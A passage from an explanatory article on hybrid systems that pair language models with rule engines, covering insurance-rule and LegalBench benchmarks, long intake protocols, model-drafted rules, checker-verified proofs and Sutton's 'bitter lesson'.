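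Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models changed without notice. Chance is unlikely to explain the change in Opus 4.6, which had given 70 wrong answers in a row to scenarios it now mostly got right, but it could easily explain why Sonnet 4.6 got two fewer right. A difference in the test software is harder to rule out. The team reports using the same prompt and software both times, but it had already traced one wrong result to its own software and suspected the same of another.

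In the first of these, GPT-5.3 appeared to get only 3 of 11 difficult insurance scenarios right because the software had cut off some of its responses before it gave an answer. The corrected score was 7. In the second, GPT-5.4 also appeared to get 7 of the 11 right when set to do only a little reasoning. A repeat test gave 11 out of 11, and nobody could find a saved script that produced the original figure, so the team retracted the finding. They could not retest GPT-5.3 in April because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

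Even if the models did change, that results from how companies offer them and is not true of language models in general. An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the same weights for years. It would still have to test the model on its own rules, but the test results would not go out of date without its knowledge.

### A harder set and an outside benchmark

Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios because the strongest models had nearly reached 100%. They recorded the expected answer to each scenario, and the reasons for it, before running the engine. They did not change the engine's rules.

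| System | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Rule engine | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning setting | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, default setting | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 |

All three imperfect scores came from wrongly approving the same claim for access damage. The project is worth £200 million, which is enough for access damage to be covered, but the claim fails an earlier condition because the damage did not result from the part's failure. GPT-5.4 made this mistake at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning, but got the scenario right at the low setting, where it reasoned about every scenario. One different answer out of 20 is weak evidence of a general effect, but it is a reason to try the reasoning setting before building a rule base.

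The team also used LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks that other researchers had designed. Its cases are ordinary text, which a rule engine cannot read, so Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine then applied the rules. This combination got 900 of 949 cases right across nine tasks.

The team chose three of the nine tasks because they suited the engine. On one of these, deciding whether evidence is hearsay, the combination got 45 of 47 cases right, while the three models working alone got between 35 and 40. The team had also seen these test cases while refining the system, which makes the result less convincing.

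The other six tasks are better evidence because the team picked them at random and held out the test cases. On those 850 cases, the combination got 8 more right than Sonnet 4.6 alone and 13 more than Opus 4.7, but neither difference was statistically significant. Most of these tasks asked whether a single clause or post fell into some category, so there was little logic for the engine to carry out.

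The combination beat GPT-5.4 by a much larger margin, but mainly because of the prompt GPT-5.4 was given. On one task about contract clauses, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 304 of 308 cases when the prompt included worked examples. Removing the examples raised its accuracy on the 154 test cases from 54% to 93%, compared with 97% for the combination.

The benefit of adding an engine also depended on the model. On the full set of 94 hearsay cases, adding one raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 77% to 90% but Opus 4.7's only from 83% to 86%. All these models date from April 2026 or earlier, and the stronger ones released since may benefit even less from an engine on rules of this length.

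### Long protocols and complete lists

A real case may involve many more rules than one insurance clause. Handschuh and colleagues tested systems on invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions, each ending in a decision. In one design, a language model received all the rules in its prompt and ran the whole interview. In the hybrid design, rules determined each question and the decision, while the model only worded the questions and judged whether the replies answered them.

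| Length of interview | Model alone | Hybrid system |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 questions | at least 58 of 60 correct | all correct |
| 64 questions | 39 of 60 correct | all correct |
| 96 questions | 31 of 60 correct | all correct |

The hybrid system was right in all 770 runs. Working alone, the model made 50 errors at the two longest interview lengths, and 45 of them were unsafe. The group attributes these errors to the model starting to skip questions when it runs a long interview from one prompt. The hybrid system cannot skip questions this way because a rule determines which one comes next.

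The hybrid system also worked with weaker models. With reasoning turned off, the same model got 10 of 30 interviews right alone and all 30 in the hybrid system. The group then tried six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, all small enough to run locally, which matters to a hospital or agency that cannot send its records to an outside company. On single decisions, a 9-billion-parameter model was good enough for the hybrid system, but none of the six met the group's standard alone.

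A model alone had difficulty listing every item that met a condition, even when it could judge the items one by one. On a portfolio of 100 agreements spread over 376 documents, a model set to low reasoning effort answered questions about single decisions correctly but failed all six questions that required a complete list. The hybrid system, which extracted the facts once and used rules to compile the lists, answered all ten of its questions correctly. Extraction cost 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the hybrid system would become cheaper after about 37 questions if running the rules cost nothing.

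These results favor the group's own engine and, like its study of rule reviews, mostly come from artificial tasks. However, the group also reported a test in which its hybrid system at first did worse than the model alone. On simulated calls to a medical advice line, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid system in 243. All the hybrid system's errors had one cause, in the step where a model judged the callers' replies. After the group corrected that step, the system got 278 of 280 right, and 199 of 200 with new callers, about the same as the model alone.

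### When a model alone is enough

For short rules and clear documents, the evidence favors using a strong model alone. In a review of five clean documents, a model was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid system, and took a third of the time. Handschuh and colleagues found no measurable difference in accuracy with up to 48 interview questions. Rules can make a weak model's results worse. An 8-billion-parameter model extracted facts with 60% accuracy alone but 45% in the hybrid system, because a rule rejected correct values when the model failed to quote the source exactly.

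The price per decision is seldom a good reason to choose a rule engine over a language model, or the reverse. Simpson and colleagues estimate about 2 cents per case for GPT-5.4 and almost nothing for their engine. For 10,000 decisions, the model would cost about $200, which would not pay for many hours of writing and checking rules. In the long interviews, the model alone and the hybrid system cost about the same after the provider's discount for repeated text.

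A rule engine is easier to justify when an organization has to show how it reached a decision, or when some actions must never happen. A model that is wrong about 1 claim in 50 would still have about a 22% chance of scoring 100% on 74 insurance scenarios. Someone can check a rule engine's encoded condition for every combination of project value and defect, as in the static checks on the computer shop's carrier table.

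The engine's consistency also makes mistakes in the rules more serious. If a programmer wrote "more than £500 million" instead of "at least £500 million", the engine would refuse claims for access damage from a design defect on every project worth exactly £500 million. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake in March but not in April, while the engine would repeat it until someone corrected the rule.

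## Ways to combine learned models with rules

A rule engine applies its rules the same way every time, but it cannot read an engineer's report or understand a caller. A language model can do both, so a hybrid system usually gives the model the work that involves language and keeps the rules in a form that an engine can run. Handschuh and colleagues catalog thirteen ways to connect the two. These four show the main choices:

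| Arrangement | What the model supplies | What the rules or checker do | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Proposed facts from a document | Accept or reject each fact, then decide the case | Valid reasoning from a misread fact |
| Drafting | A proposed rule | Test the rule before a person adopts it | A wrong rule that passes every test |
| Proposing | An answer, a proof or an action | Accept or refuse it | A bad proposal that no rule forbids |
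| Steering | The wording of a question and a judgment of the reply | Choose the next question and decide the case | A misjudged reply, or a question that nobody wrote |

In all of these combinations, Handschuh and colleagues require model output to enter the engine as data. The engine never runs a rule or code just because a model wrote it. If a model is given a letter and outputs "approve this claim", the engine records only that the model produced this output for a particular prompt on a particular date. The record has no effect unless a rule uses it.

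The engine must also distinguish between a failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgment and an unknown fact. Two systems from a programming contest got this wrong. One recorded "yes" whenever it could not reach the model, and the other recorded "clean" when it could not read a reply.

### A model reads, and rules decide

The construction policy from the nationality-act benchmark pays for access damage on projects worth at least £100 million, or at least £500 million if the defect was in the design. Suppose a contractor on a £200 million project cuts through a wall with no defects to reach a failed beam, and claims £80,000 for the wall. The claim meets the policy's other conditions, so payment depends on whether the beam's defect was in the design. The engineer's report reads, "The beam was too thin for the load. The fabricator had followed the drawings exactly."

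The system handles the claim in five steps:

1. A rule finds that the claim has no recorded cause and requests one, attaching the report.
2. The model replies with a cause and a quotation that supports it.
3. An ordinary program outside the engine checks whether the quotation occurs in the report, and stores the reply along with the result.
4. Another rule accepts the cause as a fact if the quotation is genuine and the cause is on a list of permitted values.
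5. The policy's rules use the accepted fact to decide the claim.

Suppose the model replies "materials" and quotes the report's first sentence. The quotation is genuine and "materials" is a permitted value, so the engine accepts it and reasons as follows:

```
The project is worth at least £100 million.    true
The defect is not in the design.               true, since it is in the materials
Therefore the policy covers the access damage.
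```

Every step is valid, but the answer is wrong. The report's second sentence shows that the drawings specified a beam that was too thin, so the defect was in the design and the policy does not pay. An auditor who read only the engine's trace would find nothing wrong. Handschuh and colleagues note that nobody can detect this kind of error from the reply alone. Detecting it takes a second human reader or a comparison with another source.

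In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such safeguards help. Their system lets the model report only certain kinds of fact. In the insurance example, the model could report the cause of the defect, but only a rule could conclude that the policy covers the claim. The model reads each case twice, and the system answers only if both readings lead to the same result.

One of the tests had 240 legal questions that each required a chain of two to four steps. Some chains were missing a link, so the conclusion did not follow. The scores below count unanswered questions as errors.

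| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model reasoning in text | 84.6% |
| Model reasoning in text, with the relevant rules supplied | 87.9% |
| Model reads once, solver reasons | 98.8% |
| Model reads twice with restricted facts, solver reasons | 97.1% |

Most of the gain came from handing the reasoning to a solver, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules. The stricter version answered slightly fewer questions correctly, but all 233 of its answers were right, and it declined the other seven questions.

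Contracts were harder to read. On a public set of contract questions, two readings by a DeepSeek model agreed on 252 wrong answers. Li and colleagues then had a language model check the facts behind each answer against the contract. The check withheld 63 of the wrong answers and let the other 189 through, but it also withheld 51 correct answers. A model that checks facts can make the same mistake as the model that extracted them. In the beam example, the two readings and the check could all stop at the first sentence.

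The safeguards can make a system less accurate overall. On the 240 legal questions, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B tended to repeat their mistakes in the second reading. With those two models, the full system scored 7.9 points below the better of the two methods that used no solver.

Declining to answer also has a downside, which depends on what happens to the unanswered cases. On a set of medical calculations, the system using a model called Seed answered 78% of the questions and got 92.9% of those right, or 72.5% of all the questions. When Li and colleagues sent the remaining questions to the same model without the safeguards, overall accuracy rose to 90.1%. The additional answers had no checked derivation, so a hospital would need to label them differently.

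This arrangement is especially useful when an answer draws on many documents, as with Handschuh and colleagues' portfolio of 100 agreements. Their hybrid system also checked whether the extraction was complete, so it could answer "unknown" when a value was missing instead of returning a shorter list without warning.

### A model drafts rules, and a person adopts them

A model can also draft the rules before any case arrives. Handschuh and colleagues had a model draft a rule from a policy sentence, "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt", and a short description of the rule language. A checker made sure that the draft could only conclude that a claim needs a receipt, then ran it on six cases that the model had not seen. If the draft failed, the model received it back with the checker's message and tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts. A draft that passed went to a person as a recommendation.

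All five runs produced a rule that passed the six cases. Three succeeded on the first attempt, and two after the model corrected a syntax error. The model's success at repairing errors depended heavily on the wording of the error messages. When the message was only "expected ';'", the model repaired 5 of 10 faulty drafts at the first request. When the message included an explanation that semicolons, not commas, separate the parts of a condition, it repaired all 10. In a larger trial with 12 policies, including the fix in the message raised successful repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

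These policies were short, and a rule can pass the tests and still be wrong. If the hidden cases included claims for 400 and 600 francs but none for exactly 500, a draft that required receipts for "500 francs or more" would pass even if the policy said "more than 500 francs." The person adopting the rule would have to catch the error.

*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) describes a program that uses a model to write whole knowledge bases in Prolog. The program prompts the model for concepts related to a topic, such as Plato, then prompts it about each of those concepts in turn. It writes the replies as Prolog facts, which an expert can read and correct.

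The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, both from early 2025, on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. They checked ten random lines per topic by hand for each model and found 248 of 250 correct for Claude and 249 for GPT-4.1. An automatic comparison with the public database Wikidata confirmed only 36 of 76 facts, mostly because of faults in the comparison. For example, a search for "Hamlet" found a 1948 film instead of Shakespeare's play. After the researchers corrected such mismatches and excluded 14 facts that the comparison could not settle, 60 of the remaining 62 were right.

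Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that generating about 25,000 facts this way takes an hour and costs $10.50. At 99.2% accuracy, about 200 of those facts would be wrong. An expert who spent one minute on each fact would need more than 400 hours to check them all.

The study is also weak evidence about expert systems, even though its title uses that term for the programs. The researchers mostly checked ordinary reference knowledge, such as when an author was born. To test whether the programs ran, they loaded each file and queried it for any concept it contained. They did not test whether the models could write rules that decide a case correctly.

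### A model proposes, and a checker accepts or refuses

Suppose the insurer also lets a model act on the contractor's claim. The model proposes one action at a time, and the engine carries out only those that the rules permit:

1. The model proposes paying the contractor £80,000.
2. A rule refuses because any payment above £50,000 needs a manager's approval, and the engine sends this reason back to the model.
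3. The model proposes asking a manager, and a rule permits that.

A limit on the number of steps stops a model that keeps proposing forbidden actions. In Handschuh and colleagues' version, the model's statement that the task is finished is also only a proposal, which a rule accepts if the record shows that the required work was done.

Rules stop only what the people who wrote them thought to forbid. If the model proposed two payments of £40,000, a rule that checked each payment separately would permit both. A rule that forbids paying uncovered claims would also fail to stop a payment based on the misread report, because it would rely on the accepted fact that the defect was in the materials. A manager who read the report might object to the payment.

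Handschuh and colleagues have not yet measured this arrangement separately, but they cite a 2024 study by Kambhampati and colleagues. In one planning task from that study, a language model alone produced workable plans about 12% of the time. The rate rose to 82% when a checker reported the errors and the model tried again.

The arrangement works best when the checker can test everything that matters. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he writes, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so users have to trust only a little code.

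Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. People can trust the result without reading every line, provided that Lean accepts the proof and the final theorem is stated correctly.

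Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same method to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code, and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on many automatically generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A proof can cover every input up to a stated size, instead of only the inputs a test tries.

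According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 places where a test program calls a library. They show that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not show that the library's output is correct, so a library that decoded a photograph into the wrong colors without crashing would still satisfy them.

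### Rules decide what to ask and when

MYCIN's rules already determined its next question, but physicians had to answer in terms that the program recognized. A language model removes that restriction. Handschuh and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about university admission:

1. A rule selects the question of which master's program the applicant means, and a model words it.
2. The applicant replies, "the Master".
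3. A second model judges whether the reply names one of the two programs, and returns "not answered" with a reason.
4. A rule has the first model ask again, using the reason to improve the wording.
5. If the second attempt also fails, a rule passes the applicant to an admissions officer.

This design produced the 770 correct interviews described in the last section. Rules can also split a single decision into steps. When an 8-billion-parameter model sorted customer requests into 77 categories, its accuracy was 6 percentage points higher if rules had it choose a group of categories first and then a category within that group.

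The second model's judgments are a weak point, as the errors on the simulated medical advice line showed. The names of its verdicts can also cause errors. If the system asks a caller about chest pain and the caller says no, a second model limited to "yes" and "no" would say "yes" because the caller answered the question. Another part of the system could then take that "yes" as a report of chest pain. Handschuh and colleagues therefore use "answered" and "not answered".

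A fixed protocol also leaves out anything its designers did not foresee. The contractor might mention that the same beam had failed once before, which a good claims handler would ask about. If no rule covers earlier failures, the system moves on to its next question. An order form with no field for batteries is brittle in the same way. Ending with an open question and having a person read the replies would help.

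### Does the uncertainty move to the specification?

Simpson and colleagues make a general argument for hybrid systems by separating three tasks: finding the right source text, turning it into formal rules, and executing those rules. Their engine guarantees only the execution. They argue that this moves uncertainty from individual decisions, where nobody sees it, to the *specification*, the formal statement of what the system should do. People can test a specification and keep a record of its versions.

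When a provider updates its language model, the rules an engine has already compiled stay the same. Someone who finds a mistake in a rule can correct it once for all future cases, then rerun saved test cases to see whether the correction changed anything else.

However, the argument works best when the system receives the facts as labeled values, as it did in the group's main benchmark. In the LegalBench tests, a model had to extract the facts from text, and 46 of the combined system's 49 errors came from the six randomly chosen tasks. Those tasks involved little logic, so nearly all the difficulty was in reading the text. Uncertainty about the model's reading remains in each decision, and it can change when the provider updates the model. In the beam example, the insurer would have paid a claim that the policy did not cover, even though its rules were correct.

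Moving uncertainty to the specification also helps only if someone examines the specification. Simpson and colleagues call rule authoring the bottleneck. Their main safeguard is a set of test cases written by subject experts, and another language model scores the quality of the generated rules. No independent human reviewers have compared the rules with authoritative interpretations of the law. The group also leaves open whether an updated model could draft wrong rules that happen to pass all the tests.

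A hybrid system removes uncertainty from the step that applies the rules, but leaves it in the reading of each case and the writing of the rules. Some of this uncertainty cannot be moved to another part of the system. Whether an applicant has "good character", for example, depends on a judgment about that person, however carefully a programmer writes the surrounding rules.

This also limits what the machine-checked proofs imply for expert systems. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. "The program never crashes" is nearly as simple to state. But a specification for "pay every claim that this policy covers" has to include the whole policy, and the insurer and the contractor may disagree about what the policy means.

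### Which old costs fall when models draft the rules

Models can take over some of the work that made expert systems expensive:

| Old cost | What a model can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules in a formal language | Draft them and fix syntax errors | Decide whether they match the intended policy |
| Describing components such as R1's first 420 | Read manuals and fill in the attributes | Check the values and supply any that no manual lists |
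| Finding exceptions | Suggest unusual cases | Judge the cases and recall exceptions that no document mentions |
| Updating rules | Find the affected rules and draft changes | Notice that something has changed, and approve the new rules |
| Training new maintainers | Explain a rule in plain language | Recover reasons that nobody recorded |

Only the first row is based on direct measurements, which come from the drafting trials. The other rows are reasonable expectations, because models can read manuals and rule bases much faster than people.

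The history of knowledge acquisition suggests that typing the rules was never most of the work. Michie's estimate of two rules a week counted a rule only after people had found and corrected its errors. R1's experts remembered many exceptions only when they saw a wrong configuration. A model could produce trial configurations faster, but the experts would still have to recall the exceptions themselves. Digital would also have kept changing its products, no matter who wrote XCON's rules.

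Faster drafting could even create more work. A company that generates thousands of rules in an afternoon then has to review them, and the more rules it has, the more ways they can interfere with each other. R1 seemed easy to extend only at first, and the drafting studies cover single sentences and newly generated files, not rule bases that people have maintained for years.

### The bitter lesson

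Combining learned models with rules may be unnecessary if general models keep improving. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but later a more general method, based on search or learning, outperforms them by using much more computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

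On one view, hybrid systems are temporary. Engineers add rules to make up for what the current model does badly, and the next model no longer needs them. This fits the results on nested insurance exceptions, where three models that Simpson and colleagues tested in April 2026 answered every scenario in the main set correctly.

Stein and colleagues compared general models with networks trained for a single task, using five tasks. Some of those networks came from Scallop, one of three frameworks that *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) examines. Such frameworks use logic during training. For example, a network can learn to recognize handwritten digits from pictures labeled only with the digits' sum, because a rule for addition connects the digits to their sum. The general models beat the specially trained networks by 39 and 15 percentage points on two tasks. The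 trained networks led by 11 to 31 points on the other three, but their lead shrank on at least two of these as the general models got larger.

Stein and colleagues nevertheless kept the hand-written program that turned symbols into answers. They argue that general models should replace the specially trained part but not the program, because an explicit program is still more reliable and easier to inspect. Their tests also show that such a program can hold a system back. On one question about family relationships, the general model extracted the right facts, but the program's rules were too limited to derive the answer.

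Other researchers had already replied to Sutton. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that successful learning systems still contain a lot of human design. For instance, image-recognition networks have a structure that helps them recognize an object wherever it appears, and people collected and labeled their training data. Sutton could answer that this design is much more general than a rule about cats' whiskers. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued that learning from data alone works well when there is plenty of it, but that new or rare situations call for a model of how the world works. Welling's argument applies less to language models, which can read a new tax law on the day it takes effect, before anyone has filed a return under it.

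More importantly, laws and insurance policies differ from Sutton's examples because they define the task, just as the rule that a bishop moves diagonally is part of chess. Sutton's examples concern how to do a task well, and a better method can replace advice of that kind. Learning programs overtook hand-written advice about good chess moves, but people still had to program what counts as winning. Similarly, a general model, Claude, found a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a hand-built checker determined whether it was valid.

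Some of XCON's rules specified which parts fit together, and others determined what the program did next. Neumann objected to mixing the two. Sutton's argument is a good reason to expect general models to take over the job of choosing the next step. It is a weaker reason to discard the rules about which parts fit together, because someone still has to specify what a correct configuration is.

Even so, an explicit rule does not have to run in a rule engine, because a sufficiently reliable model could read the insurance policy and apply it correctly every time. The remaining reasons to use an engine would be to make decisions easier to audit and to block actions that must never happen. Accuracy will also be a reason until models are more reliable with long protocols and large collections of documents, where a model alone still made many errors in the 2026 tests.
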